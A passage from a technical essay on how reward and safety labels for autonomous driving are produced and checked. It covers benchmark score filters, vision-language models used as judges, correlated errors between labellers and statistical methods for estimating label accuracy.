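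The result also depends on which pairs researchers keep. Sun and colleagues reused this test set after removing pairs they considered ambiguous, which left 862. They report that choosing the path closer to the human's, which is always the human path itself, matched the preferences in 70.53% of those pairs, or 608. If the labels are unchanged, the human path had won in all 304 pairs they removed, and 304 is also the number of progress-only pairs that the human path won. Sun and colleagues say that in many ambiguous pairs both paths were safe and differed only slightly in progress. But the counts suggest that in all the remaining progress-only pairs, the annotator wanted the car to go further. If so, a judge that simply favours speed would get all of them right.

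### Asking people about the human drivers

When a driver scores badly, someone has to decide whether the driver or the rule was at fault. Sun and colleagues computed rule-based scores for the human driving in more than 300,000 recorded 20-second clips. They then picked out low-scoring segments and asked annotators whether the driver had followed reasonable practice given the situation. Annotators answered yes or no and briefly explained why.

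Annotators labelled 10,732 segments, which the team cut into 33,577 two-second windows. Based on the annotators' answers, 15.3% of the windows were classed as driving failures, for reasons including poor lane keeping, broken traffic rules and too little space around the car. The annotators considered the driving in the other 84.7% reasonable, even though it had scored low on the rules.

The 15.3% failure rate comes from windows of human driving that had already scored badly, so ordinary driving presumably contains a smaller share of failures. Annotators didn't judge the high-scoring windows, so we can't tell whether the rules catch most bad driving. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that low-scoring windows make up 5% of all windows and that people would object to 1% of the high-scoring ones. Failures would then make up about 0.8% of all windows in the low-scoring group and 0.95%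 in the high-scoring group, so the rules would have missed more than half of the bad driving.

That unexamined majority could include a driver who passes a school at the speed limit while children are arriving, because the drive breaks no rule in the table and makes excellent progress. To find such cases, researchers would also need to show annotators a random sample of high-scoring windows.

### Cancelling a penalty when the human broke the same rule

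NAVSIM v2 deals with undeserved penalties by using the human driver as a reference in each scene. *CLOVER* (2026), another study that uses the benchmark, writes the adjustment for a sub-score m as

$$\text{filter}_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the human driver scores 0 on } m, \\ \text{the planned path's own score on } m & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the example with the van, the human driver scores 0 for lane keeping, so the filter changes that sub-score to 1. The swerve's total rises from 0.86 to 0.98 while the slower path stays at 0.91, so the ranking now matches the annotator's usual preference. In the mirror-image scene, the human kept to the lane, so the penalty for swerving remains. The filter supplies some of the missing context without anyone describing it.

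The filter also makes part of the consistency check meaningless. The lane keeping score can only be 0 or 1. If a team scores the human path with the filter on, every 0 becomes a 1, and the average is 1.00 however badly the rule fits people's driving. The same applies to the scores for traffic lights, drivable area, time to collision and history comfort. Song and colleagues' average of 0.87 for lane keeping must therefore come from unfiltered scores.

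The filter acts only on a score of exactly 0, so it doesn't change the progress score of a driver who covers 70% of the reference distance and scores 0.70. According to *WA-JEPA*, the benchmark's code doesn't filter extended comfort either, although Cao and colleagues' published formula does. If we use Song and colleagues' averages for progress and extended comfort and set the other sub-scores to 1, the human score rises from 0.90 to about 0.95. A team that looked only at the higher score might think the rules had improved.

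The filter also does not account for how badly each driver broke a rule. If the human drifted 0.6 metres from the lane centre for slightly over two seconds, a planned path that spends all four seconds half in the next lane also avoids the lane-keeping penalty. If the human ran a red light, a system can run it without penalty. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter might hide important failures, because human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety". If the proportions in Sun and colleagues' annotations carried over, cancelling penalties would be justified about 85% of the time and would excuse bad driving the rest of the time. This is a rough estimate, because the annotations come from different recordings and include driving that scored low without scoring 0.

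Some scenes also have no human driving to compare with. In its second stage, NAVSIM v2 tests a system from positions near the recorded route, using artificial images of what its cameras would see there. *WA-JEPA* notes that the filter doesn't apply in these scenes. A system that reasonably swerves in one therefore still loses points.

These choices matter more once a score becomes part of training. *Drive-JEPA* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) trains a system on several good paths for each scene instead of just the recorded one. It groups more than 100,000 recorded paths into 8,192 typical ones, scores all of these in every training scene with EPDMS, and uses high-scoring paths as extra examples. People drove the original paths, but EPDMS scores determine which of them suit a new scene. *DriveVLA-M0* (Xing, Zheng et al., 2026) relies on the recorded driver instead. It stores scenes where its system's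 plan scored below a threshold, with the human path as the correct answer, and uses them to adjust the system when it meets a similar scene. If the human also drove badly in a stored scene, the system learns from a bad example.

### Why driving doesn't determine a reward

Even perfect driving would leave much of a reward undetermined. In the earlier pedestrian example, which used invented weights for the Surrey formula, stopping earns a higher total than driving on only if the danger weight ζ is above about 0.19. If a driver stops, and we assume that drivers always pick the option with the higher total, ζ must be at least 0.19. But it could be 0.2 or 200, and the labels on frames with the safety flag up would differ enormously between those two values.

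Watching the same driver in other situations would narrow the range. For example, if the driver doesn't stop when the pedestrian is further away, that sets an upper limit on ζ. Some ambiguity would remain however much driving the team recorded, because rewards that differ only in scale or by potential shaping have the same best policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) covers which differences between rewards can't be recovered from demonstrations, which can't be recovered from comparisons between trajectories, and when this matters. If the remaining candidates all produce the same driving, a team can use any of them to train a policy, but they aren't interchangeable for checking whether the label on one frame matches a person's judgement of it.

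Real drivers also make mistakes, so researchers have to assume something about how often and in what way. A common assumption is that people choose better options more often, but not always:

$$P(\text{stop}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G_{\text{stop}} - G_{\text{go}})}}.$$

Here G is the total reward for each option, and β measures how reliably the driver picks the better one. If a driver stops nine times out of ten, β times the difference in reward between stopping and driving on must be about 2.2. Stopping is then better by 2.2 points if β is 1, and by 22 points if β is 0.1. Both values fit the recordings equally well. So does a β of −1, which would describe a driver who thinks driving on is better by 2.2 points but usually stops.

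The recordings don't rule out that last possibility, implausible as it is. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that behaviour alone doesn't uniquely determine both what someone wants and how they go about getting it. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one. Researchers therefore need an assumption about what people want or how they err that doesn't come from observing behaviour.

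In ordinary driving too, a driver who passes a hidden crossing at 30 mph may have seen the risk and accepted it, or may never have noticed the crossing. Only the first explanation implies a low penalty for danger. The difference can matter, since the students in Basu and colleagues' study wanted, on average, a more defensive ride than their own driving. An eye tracker could help by recording whether the driver looked towards the crossing. A researcher could also ask the driver, but the driver would then be acting as an annotator.

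### Braking, takeovers and brain activity

Some reactions, such as braking, show how a driver judged a particular moment more directly than a whole path does. The A2D2 recordings include the car's speed and braking, so the Surrey team could test whether drivers slowed down more often in the frames that the program flagged than in similar frames that it didn't. If they didn't, the flag might be unreliable. But a driver who saw the danger early may already be going slowly by the flagged frame, and drivers also brake for red lights and queues. The comparison would have to account for the car's speed and exclude other reasons for slowing.

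A takeover, when a person supervising an automated car takes back control, is a judgement of the car's driving. It suggests that the person didn't want the car to continue as it was. Takeovers happen during normal testing, so they need no separate labelling session. But recordings of people driving the car themselves, such as A2D2, can't contain any.

Turning a takeover into reward labels still requires some guesswork. People need time to react, so if a supervisor takes over 1.5 seconds after the car makes a mistake, the mistake is 15 steps earlier in a program that runs at ten steps per second. The supervisor may also have taken over for an unrelated reason, such as a change of destination. The absence of a takeover is even harder to interpret, because the supervisor may have approved of the driving, disliked it without feeling endangered, or failed to notice a pedestrian. If a team labels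 every uninterrupted moment as good, then each time a supervisor misses a pedestrian, the team repeats the Surrey annotator's mistake with the pedestrian behind the road sign.

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) try to derive a driving reward from people's brain activity. The brain can respond to an event within a fraction of a second, before a person presses a pedal or states an opinion, so brain signals might help with the timing problem. They could also reveal unease too mild to cause a takeover.

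A strong response doesn't necessarily mean disapproval, though. Someone may be startled when a child runs out, even if the car brakes perfectly, or stay calm while the car passes a hidden pedestrian too fast. To learn which responses indicate bad driving, researchers would have to compare them with what people say about the same moments. They would also need people to wear sensors while riding in the car or watching the footage, so labelling existing recordings this way would still require showing them to people.

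## Can a vision-language model replace annotators?

A vision-language model can stand in for an annotator by grading camera frames to produce reward labels, or by checking labels from another source, such as the Surrey formula. Researchers have tried both. Combining them is risky, since a model that checks a similar model's labels may agree with them only because both models make the same mistakes.

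### Grading every frame

In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Asodia and colleagues had VideoLLaMA3-2B, a small vision-language model, label their simulated drives. For each step, a program gave the model one or more camera frames, details of the car's motion and, as examples, the rewards from the three most similar moments in a set of reference drives. The researchers prompted the model to give a reward between −1 and 1 that accounted for safety, comfort and efficiency, with a sentence or two of reasoning.

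The example rewards came from the CARLA simulator, so the model's task was to extend the simulator's rewards to new frames. Even a perfect performance wouldn't have shown that its rewards matched people's judgements. Each sequence of frames was also centred on the step being judged, so the model could sometimes see what happened next. A fair judgement of the car's action should leave that information out.

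The model took about 60 hours to label the frames, at roughly ten seconds each, while the Surrey program took half an hour in total. Most of the model's negative rewards were close to −0.5, −0.85 or −0.95, with no gradual transition to the positive ones. Asodia and colleagues conclude that the model can reliably label clearly safe and clearly unsafe moments but may do badly on those in between.

They then trained policies on the model's labels and ran the same collision tests as before. This table adds up the results over all six combinations of traffic and occlusion, so each figure is out of 600 drives:

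| Algorithm | Successes, Surrey labels | Successes, model's labels | Collisions, Surrey labels | Collisions, model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 576 | 531 | 13 | 20 |
| CQL | 446 | 464 | 6 | 9 |
| BPPO | 565 | 433 | 35 | 163 |

The worst results came from BPPO in high traffic, where the policy trained on the model's labels succeeded in 67% of drives with partial occlusion and 58% with full occlusion. With the Surrey labels, the rates were 90% and 91%. Cars trained on the model's labels also stopped just over a metre from pedestrians, compared with about three metres with the Surrey labels. These differences are much too large to be chance variation between drives. A collision test can therefore detect labels that are bad enough, even when the algorithm begins by imitating a good driver.

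The order reversed with CQL, so a researcher who had tried only CQL might have preferred the model's labels. In high traffic, the policy trained on the model's labels succeeded in 95% and 57% of drives, compared with 87% and 42% for the Surrey labels, mainly because it stalled less often.

Asodia and colleagues advise against using these models to reward individual frames, partly because it's slow and partly because the labels are hard to explain. They suggest using the models to label whole trajectories or to choose between trajectories. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes the second approach and calls the model a "scalable proxy for the human annotators". The model compares two clips and picks the first, the second or neither. A program then fits a reward function that tends to give the chosen clips higher total rewards. The option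 to pick neither is useful because people in Metcalf and colleagues' study often judged two clips equally good.

VideoLLaMA3-2B has only about two billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than some other models, so its failures are weak evidence of what a stronger model could do.

### Labels from rules and a larger model

*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model for a narrower task. The team, from Tsinghua University and the electric-car maker Xiaomi EV, wanted a reward model that could score a planned path from a camera image, without a map or the exact positions of other vehicles. To train it, they collected about 200,000 paths. Some were the human driver's. The others, which included plenty of bad driving, came from planning programs or a library of recorded movements.

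Each path received seven scores. Five came from rules like those in EPDMS, covering collisions, the drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort. A sixth rule checked whether the car followed its navigation command by measuring how far the path ended to the left or right of the human driver's endpoint. Only the seventh score, for legality, came from a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-35B, which gave 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 for neither.

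Qwen3.5 also explained the rule-based scores, but it had already received them, so its reasoning justified the scores instead of leading to them. To help the model, a program drew the path on the image and marked any collision or departure from the road, but those marks wouldn't help it detect a red light.

Chen and colleagues don't describe any human check of the labels. Their finished model matched the legality labels on 97.6% of 5,000 test samples, but this figure measures agreement with Qwen3.5. Few paths in their data break either traffic rule, so a model that called every path legal would probably score well too.

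Among the models tested without special training, two small versions of Qwen3.5 came closest to the legality labels, scoring 80.6% and 78.8%. The best model from another family scored 73.8%. A larger version of Qwen3.5 produced those labels, so the small versions may have scored well by repeating its mistakes. But they also did best on navigation commands, where a rule produced the labels, so they may understand these scenes better. People could check a sample of the legality labels to estimate how many are wrong and see whether the small versions repeated those errors.

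The labels can still be useful for training. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in CARLA, a policy's driving score rose from 40.2 to 51.4 after training on the reward model's predictions. Training directly on the rules gave 55.0, and adding the model's command and legality scores to the rules gave 57.1. Comfort fell from 42.9 to 19.2, 14.8 and 11.4, respectively, so passengers might not prefer the policy with the highest driving score.

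### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Suppose that one program labels frames as safe or unsafe, a second program checks them, and each is wrong on a fraction p of frames. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong about the same frame is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so in these cases the checker confirms a mistake. With p set to 20%, the results are:

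| Correlation between errors | Frames where the two agree | Wrong labels among those frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 6% |
| 0.21 | 75% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 14% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% |

Agreement goes up as the check becomes less useful. A team that saw 84% agreement might trust its labels more than a team that saw 68%, even though more of its confirmed labels would be wrong.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 for ten language models judging several sets of preference data. These studies do not establish the figure for driving footage, which could be higher because some pedestrians are hard for any model to see.

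Using a checker from another company may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, which suggests that switching would help. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. A stronger checker may not solve it either, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities improve.

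*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of judge made correlated errors, and that using more expensive versions from each company didn't remove the correlation. The researchers note that disagreement between human raters could be one of several causes. If the human label is wrong, two models that are both right will appear to share an error. For example, two models that noticed the pedestrian behind the road sign would both have disagreed with the Surrey annotator.

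A vision-language model might be a better check on the Surrey program than on another model of its own kind. It probably wouldn't misinterpret painted road markings, as the program seems to have done. At ten seconds per frame, it could review all 1,315 Audi frames in under four hours. It could find bugs, but if it differed from the program on how cautious to be, someone would still have to decide which was closer to people's judgement.

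*Commit2Drive* (2026) shows how to run such a review carefully. Qwen3-VL-32B reviewed sentences about 600 simulated driving frames and judged whether a proposed decision was admissible in another 300 cases. The researchers shuffled the items and hid each sentence's source and the rule-based program's verdict from the model. For the decisions, they also hid the car's future motion. Human experts then checked a random sample of the records. Hiding the program's verdict prevents the model from copying it, but only the human check can find errors that the model and the program both made.

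### Learning one annotator's preferences

Song and colleagues trained a vision-language model, also called DriveCritic, to choose the better of two paths. It receives images from three cameras, a map showing both paths, the car's speed and acceleration, and the EPDMS scores for progress and lane keeping. On the 1,166 test pairs, various judges matched the annotator's choice this often:

| Judge | Agreement with the annotator |
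|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 48.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% |
| Image classifier trained on the task | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after training) | 76.0% |
| Always choosing the human driver's path | 78.2% |

The last row comes from the preference counts given earlier. Training clearly helped DriveCritic, which began slightly below chance.

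GPT-5 did much better with instructions based on the annotator's written guideline. On the pairs that differed only in progress, it matched the annotator 82% of the time, while always choosing the more popular option would have given 60.4%. The 55.2% in the table covers both kinds of pair, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 55.2% and 82% to the instructions. The annotator also refined the guideline while labelling the same test pairs, so GPT-5 might do worse on new ones.

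Song and colleagues used GPT-5 with these instructions to label 1,938 progress-only pairs for training. For the other 2,626 training pairs, they assumed the human driver's path was better. If the error rates from the test pairs carried over, about one in eight training labels would differ from the annotator's choice. DriveCritic still reached 76%, although nobody had labelled its training pairs individually. This is encouraging for saving annotators' time, because one person's guideline helped to label thousands of pairs.

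DriveCritic isn't very consistent, though. Its choice changed in 18% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two paths. It was right in one order and wrong in the other on each of those pairs, so it was right in both orders on only about 67% of all pairs. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't measure agreement between people, so it's hard to tell whether 76% is poor or close to what a second expert would achieve.

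### Choosing which rules apply

In DriveJudge, Sun and colleagues don't ask the vision-language model for a score. The model looks at the scene and the planned path and marks each of seven rules as "Useful" or "Questionable". A program then applies the useful ones:

$$S = \prod_{m \in \text{NC, DAC, DDC}} (g_m s_m + 1 - g_m)\cdot\frac{\sum_{m \in \text{TTC, EP, LK, comfort}} g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_{m \in \text{TTC, EP, LK, comfort}} g_m w_m}.$$

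Here s is the path's score on a rule, w is the rule's weight, and g is 1 if the model keeps the rule and 0 if it drops it. The abbreviations are the same as in EPDMS.

This can help in the earlier example of a van blocking the lane. If the model drops the lane-keeping rule because of the van, the swerve's score rises from 0.86 to 0.98 and the slower path's score falls from 0.91 to 0.89. In a scene without a van, the model can keep the rule, and the path that stays in lane scores higher.

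The model can also drop a rule by mistake. If it drops the collision rule, a path that hits someone gets no penalty for the collision itself. The prompt reduces this risk by stating that the collision rules are always critical. The model is also limited to choosing among faults that the seven rules measure. The annotators' examples of unreasonable driving include a car running a red light, but none of the rules covers traffic lights or accounts for a nearby school.

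Sun and colleagues trained the model on human verdicts about whether recorded driving was reasonable. If annotators approved of the driving but a rule gave it a low score, they assumed that the rule didn't apply and trained the model to drop it. They set the thresholds for a low score to match the verdicts as closely as possible. Even when the verdicts determined which rules to drop, the scores agreed with only 93.8% of them. Matching the remaining 6% would require better rules or a different formula.

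The method was tested on 1,083 two-second windows of driving. Accuracy is the share of windows a judge classifies correctly when scores above 0.7 count as reasonable. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable window scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, so random guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "reasonable" | 76.7% | 50.0% |
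| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 65.7% | 56.6% |
| EPDMS | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| Simple classifier trained on human verdicts | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| DriveJudge, 8-billion-parameter version | 80.9% | 78.9% |

Because 76.7% of the windows were reasonable, a judge that gave every window a score of 0.95 would match GPT-5.4's accuracy without catching any bad driving. GPT-5.4's scores did vary, but they didn't separate good windows from bad ones. Its AUC of 48.6% can't be distinguished from guessing, since random scores would usually give an AUC within about four points of 50% with this many windows.

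DriveJudge is only four points more accurate than always answering "reasonable", but it ranks the windows much better, as measured by AUC. That ranking would help a team decide which recordings a person should look at first.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other judges. Sun and colleagues picked windows that had scored low on the rules, which made it harder for EPDMS to tell good from bad. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 had a general list of things to consider, while GPT-5 in DriveCritic used a guideline drawn from the annotators' decisions. They might have done better with such a guideline, and newer models might also do better.

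### How much the human labels contributed

Sun and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, using a version with 2 billion parameters. Training on human verdicts raised the AUC from 50.1% to 68.7% when the model scored driving directly, and from 56.1% to 78.0% when it chose which rules to apply. Before training, choosing rules was no better than applying all of them, as EPDMS does.

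The simple classifier also learned from human verdicts but reached only 58.4%, so the verdicts alone weren't enough. The vision-language model's general knowledge seems to help it learn from them. Its results also improved almost steadily as the researchers added more labelled driving, so it would probably improve further with more than the 10,732 segments that people judged.

Results on the DriveCritic pairs point the same way but should be interpreted with caution. Sun and colleagues report that DriveJudge matched 82.8% of the preferences on the 862 pairs they kept, compared with 76.3% for DriveCritic. They had also trained DriveJudge on a filtered version of DriveCritic's training pairs, whose labels came largely from GPT-5 and the assumption that the human path was better.

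Sun and colleagues report the same scores for GPT-5 (55.20%) and the image classifier (64.80%) as Song and colleagues reported on all 1,166 pairs. These two scores can't be averages of two runs on 862 pairs, although the other scores can, so Sun and colleagues probably copied them from the earlier paper. If so, the table compares judges on different sets of pairs.

The papers also disagree about who labelled the test pairs. Sun and colleagues say that GPT-4 labelled them and people verified the labels. Song and colleagues, who created the pairs, say that their main author annotated the entire test set, and they mention GPT-5 only for training data. Song and colleagues' account is more detailed and more likely to be right, and Sun and colleagues may have confused the test set with the training set. If a GPT model had produced the test labels, GPT-5's score would partly measure its agreement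 with a related model, though a score of 55% gives no sign of that. The two papers share two authors, so DriveJudge isn't an independent replication of DriveCritic.

It seems plausible from these results that once people have judged one set of driving recordings, a trained model can judge any number of similar ones. A written guideline may reduce the human work further. But DriveJudge's prompt is written for American traffic rules, and its annotators judged whether driving was reasonable, not whether a pedestrian would feel safe. A team that wanted to use it in Britain, or to represent pedestrians, would need new human verdicts to find out whether it still worked.

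A model's high agreement with people on another task can't replace those verdicts. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the language model DeepSeekV3 agreed with people on 100 responses with a Cohen's kappa of 0.96. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. But the model was comparing written answers about driving videos with reference answers, which is much easier than deciding whether a car drove well.

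*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a study of whether robot-control models' stated reasoning is faithful, uses a better procedure. Four people and Gemini answered the same five questions about 100 records. The researchers compared Gemini's answers with each person's and with the majority's, and used Gemini in place of people only on the three questions where agreement was strong. On one of those, Gemini's kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.66 to 0.76, compared with 0.56 to 0.79 between annotators.

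The Surrey team could split its safety flag in the same way, into one question about whether a pedestrian is in the road and another about whether the car should give way. A model might match people well enough to answer the first question for every frame, while people continued to answer the second.

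## How many human labels are needed, and how reliable are they?

A team needs to know how much people's judgments of driving vary before it can decide how many to collect. The Surrey team's comparison of its labels with human ones and Song and colleagues' test set each relied on one annotator, so neither shows how often a second person would have given the same answer.

### How far people agree about driving

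Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, used enough annotators to measure this. They showed 65 people pairs of simulated videos of a car handling the same traffic situation in two ways, and asked which showed the more reasonable driving. They collected 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair. This table sorts the pairs by the share of annotators who picked the more popular video. The last column shows how often a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, matched the crowd's pooled choice.

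| Annotators choosing the more popular video | Pairs | Share of pairs | Random forest's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 11% | 61% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 9% | 65% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 19% | 76% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 16% | 83% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 45% | 93% |

Fewer than half of the pairs had more than 90% agreement among annotators. On one pair with pedestrians on a crossing, 13 people chose one video and 7 chose the other. Annotators would probably agree more on ordinary driving, because the researchers deliberately included difficult comparisons and about 14% of the pairs involved a collision.

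Some of the disagreement comes from poor information. Helou and colleagues say that their videos didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit something, and that speed and comfort are hard to judge from a simulation. Two annotators with the same values could have given different answers because they saw different things.

### What can change an annotator's answer

Driving experience may affect how annotators label safety. Asodia and colleagues want annotators with varying levels of experience because perceptions of safety differ so much. The Reasonable Crowd can't show whether experience matters, since its annotators all reported driving more than 20,000 miles in North America. They also had to pass a test on easy pairs. This screening should have removed careless raters, but it also removed new drivers and people who don't drive, many of whom use pedestrian crossings every day.

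Labels can also depend on whether annotators see a still image or a video. The Surrey annotator had to flag pedestrians who were about to cross, which depends on how they are moving. A still image of someone at the kerb with one foot raised could show a person stepping out or stepping back, and a short video would usually show which. But the Surrey program sets its flag almost entirely from the current frame, so if annotators watch video, some disagreements will arise because they had information the program lacked. Video is still a fair way to test whether the labels match human judgement. To test whether the program makes good use of the current frame, a team should also show some people only that frame.

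Waymo's raters also judged with hindsight. Xu and colleagues had them watch the whole recording and work out the correct decision before picking the critical moment. When scoring a path, the raters could move through the recording to see how the path would interact with what other road users did next. This helps them spot a collision, but if nobody stepped out from a parked van, it could also lead them to give full marks to a path that passes the van at speed.

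Neither team varied these conditions, so measuring the effects would take a study like the one outlined earlier, in which different groups get different amounts of information.

### Why agreement has a ceiling

Suppose that everyone agrees on 70% of clips and that people split 60 to 40 on the rest. The best a program can do is to give the more popular answer every time. It will then match a randomly chosen person on

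$$0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 88\%$$

of clips. No program can beat that, because whatever it answers on a divided clip, at least 40% of people will disagree.

Two randomly chosen people would agree slightly less often, on 0.7 + 0.3 × (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 86% of clips. A program that always outputs the majority label can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it is no better at judging driving.

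In the Reasonable Crowd, the median annotator matched the pooled choices 84.1% of the time. The random forest matched them 82.3% of the time, which is close to human performance. About two thirds of its errors were on pairs where at least a fifth of annotators dissented.

A model that does well on average can still make an unacceptable mistake. In one pair of videos, the car hit a pedestrian in one and another vehicle in the other. Of 34 annotators, 29 thought hitting the vehicle was more reasonable, but the random forest ranked hitting the pedestrian higher.

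The Surrey labels have no measured ceiling. On the A2D2 frames, the correlation between the program's labels and the single annotator's was only about 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. A rough calculation suggests that an unreliable annotator is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the program and the annotator make independent errors, this correlation equals the program's correlation with people's considered judgement multiplied by the annotator's. If the program's were 0.7, the annotator's would have to be about 0.08, which is hardly better than guessing. A difference in timing is a more plausible explanation. The annotator may have flagged people who were about to step out, while the program flagged them once they were in the road, so the two labelled the same danger in different frames.

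### What 318 frames can tell us

The program flagged 92 of the 318 frames that the annotator marked unsafe, or 28.9%. If each frame were an independent test, the 95% interval would be

$$0.289 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.289 \times 0.711}{318}},$$

or about 24% to 34%.

But the frames came from continuous recordings of pedestrians crossing. If the program misses someone because of painted road markings, it will probably miss the same person a fraction of a second later. The second miss adds little information. When frames come in runs of m, and r is the correlation between results within a run, n frames are worth about

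$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. Suppose the 318 frames came in runs of 20 and r was 0.5. They would then be worth about 30 independent frames, and the interval would stretch from about 13% to 45%. The result would still be poor, but far less precise than the frame count suggests.

A team should count crossings instead of frames. It needs roughly 250 clips from separate crossings to measure an agreement rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, and about 1,500 to measure it to within two.

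It also has to choose between more clips and more raters per clip. Take a budget of 3,000 judgements. Suppose that people agree with the program 80% of the time on average, but that the rate varies a lot between clips (with a variance of 0.10). The margins of error are then:

| Clips | Raters per clip | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | ±1.4 points |
| 600 | 5 | ±2.7 points |
| 100 | 30 | ±6.3 points |

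One rater per clip gives the most precise average but no information about the ceiling. Five per clip is a reasonable compromise because it shows the team which clips raters disagree on and still gives a fairly precise average.

### Estimating accuracy with no human labels

Thousands of human judgements cost money, but there is a way to measure labellers' accuracy without them. If three labellers make independent errors, we can calculate how accurate each one is from how often each pair agrees.

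Let each labeller answer +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. Multiplying two labellers' answers gives 1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. Call the average of this product E₁₂ for labellers 1 and 2, and let a₁ be twice labeller 1's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. If the errors are independent, and equally likely on safe and unsafe frames, then E₁₂ = a₁a₂. The same holds for the other two pairs. Three equations are enough to find three unknowns:

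$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{E_{12}E_{13}}{E_{23}}}.$$

Suppose labellers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of frames, 1 and 3 on 71%, and 2 and 3 on 78%. Then E₁₂ = 0.48, E₁₃ = 0.42 and E₂₃ = 0.56, which gives

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.42}{0.56}} = 0.6, \qquad a_2 = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.56}{0.42}} = 0.8, \qquad a_3 = \sqrt{\frac{0.42 \times 0.56}{0.48}} = 0.7.$$

The accuracies are therefore 80%, 90% and 85%, and nobody has looked at a single frame. (The equations also allow all three signs to be negative, so the method has to assume that the labellers do better than chance.)

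The formula can mislead because it assumes that the labellers' errors are independent. Suppose labellers 1 and 2 use the same segmentation network and share its mistakes, which raises their agreement from 74% to 85%. The formula's estimates of their accuracies then rise to about 86% and 98%, while its estimate for labeller 3, whose errors are independent, falls to 79%.

If all three labellers use the same network, the estimated accuracies can be wrong without any sign of error. Suppose the network's output leads to the right answer on 75% of frames, and each labeller then adds its own independent errors, matching the network's answer 80%, 90% and 85% of the time. The agreement rates are the same as in the first example, so the formula again gives 80%, 90% and 85%, but the true accuracies are 65%, 70% and 67.5%. The formula has measured how often each labeller matches what they have in common,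 which here is the network's answer. Adding a fourth labeller makes it possible to check whether the equations are consistent, but if it uses the same network, they will be consistent and the check won't reveal the error.

Labellers can agree often just because they favour the same answer. If three programs ignore the image and independently answer "safe" 90% of the time, each pair agrees 82% of the time, and the formula gives each program an estimated accuracy of 90%. Most frames in a driving log are safe, so this failure is a real possibility.

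Using separate sensors would help make the labellers' errors independent. A camera program, a laser scanner and a radar might well make different mistakes about whether a person is in the road. But the formula would then measure how accurately each one detects the person. It can't be used to work out how much caution people think the person's presence calls for, because the data from the three labellers contain no information about that.

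### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

With some human labels, a team can use automatic labels without having to trust them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how. Suppose the team wants to know what share of all frames a person would call unsafe. It has people label n frames, chosen at random, and runs the program on those and on N others. The estimate is

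$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i)-Y_i\bigr),$$

where f is the program's label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), Y is the person's, and the tilde marks frames that no person has labelled. The first average is the program's own answer, and the second is a correction for its bias. If the program flags 25% of the unlabelled frames, but flags three percentage points more than people do on the frames that both have labelled, the estimate is 22%.

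The 95% interval around the estimate is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}.$$

When N is very large, the second term is close to zero, and the width depends on how much the program's errors vary. With human labels alone, it would depend on how much the labels vary. The method needs fewer human labels if the errors vary less than the labels do.

The Surrey program's errors vary more. On the A2D2 frames, the program and the annotator both chose unsafe 92 times and both chose safe 762 times, the program alone chose unsafe 235 times, and the annotator alone did so 226 times. (These counts give 327 flagged frames, not the 341 that Asodia and colleagues report elsewhere, but the difference hardly affects the result.) The variance of the annotator's labels is

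$$0.242 \times 0.758 = 0.183.$$

The difference f − Y is 1 on 235 frames, −1 on 226 and 0 on the others, so its variance is about 461/1,315, or 0.35. Using the program nearly doubles the variance compared with using human labels alone. With 300 labelled frames, it would raise the margin of error from 4.8 points to 6.7.

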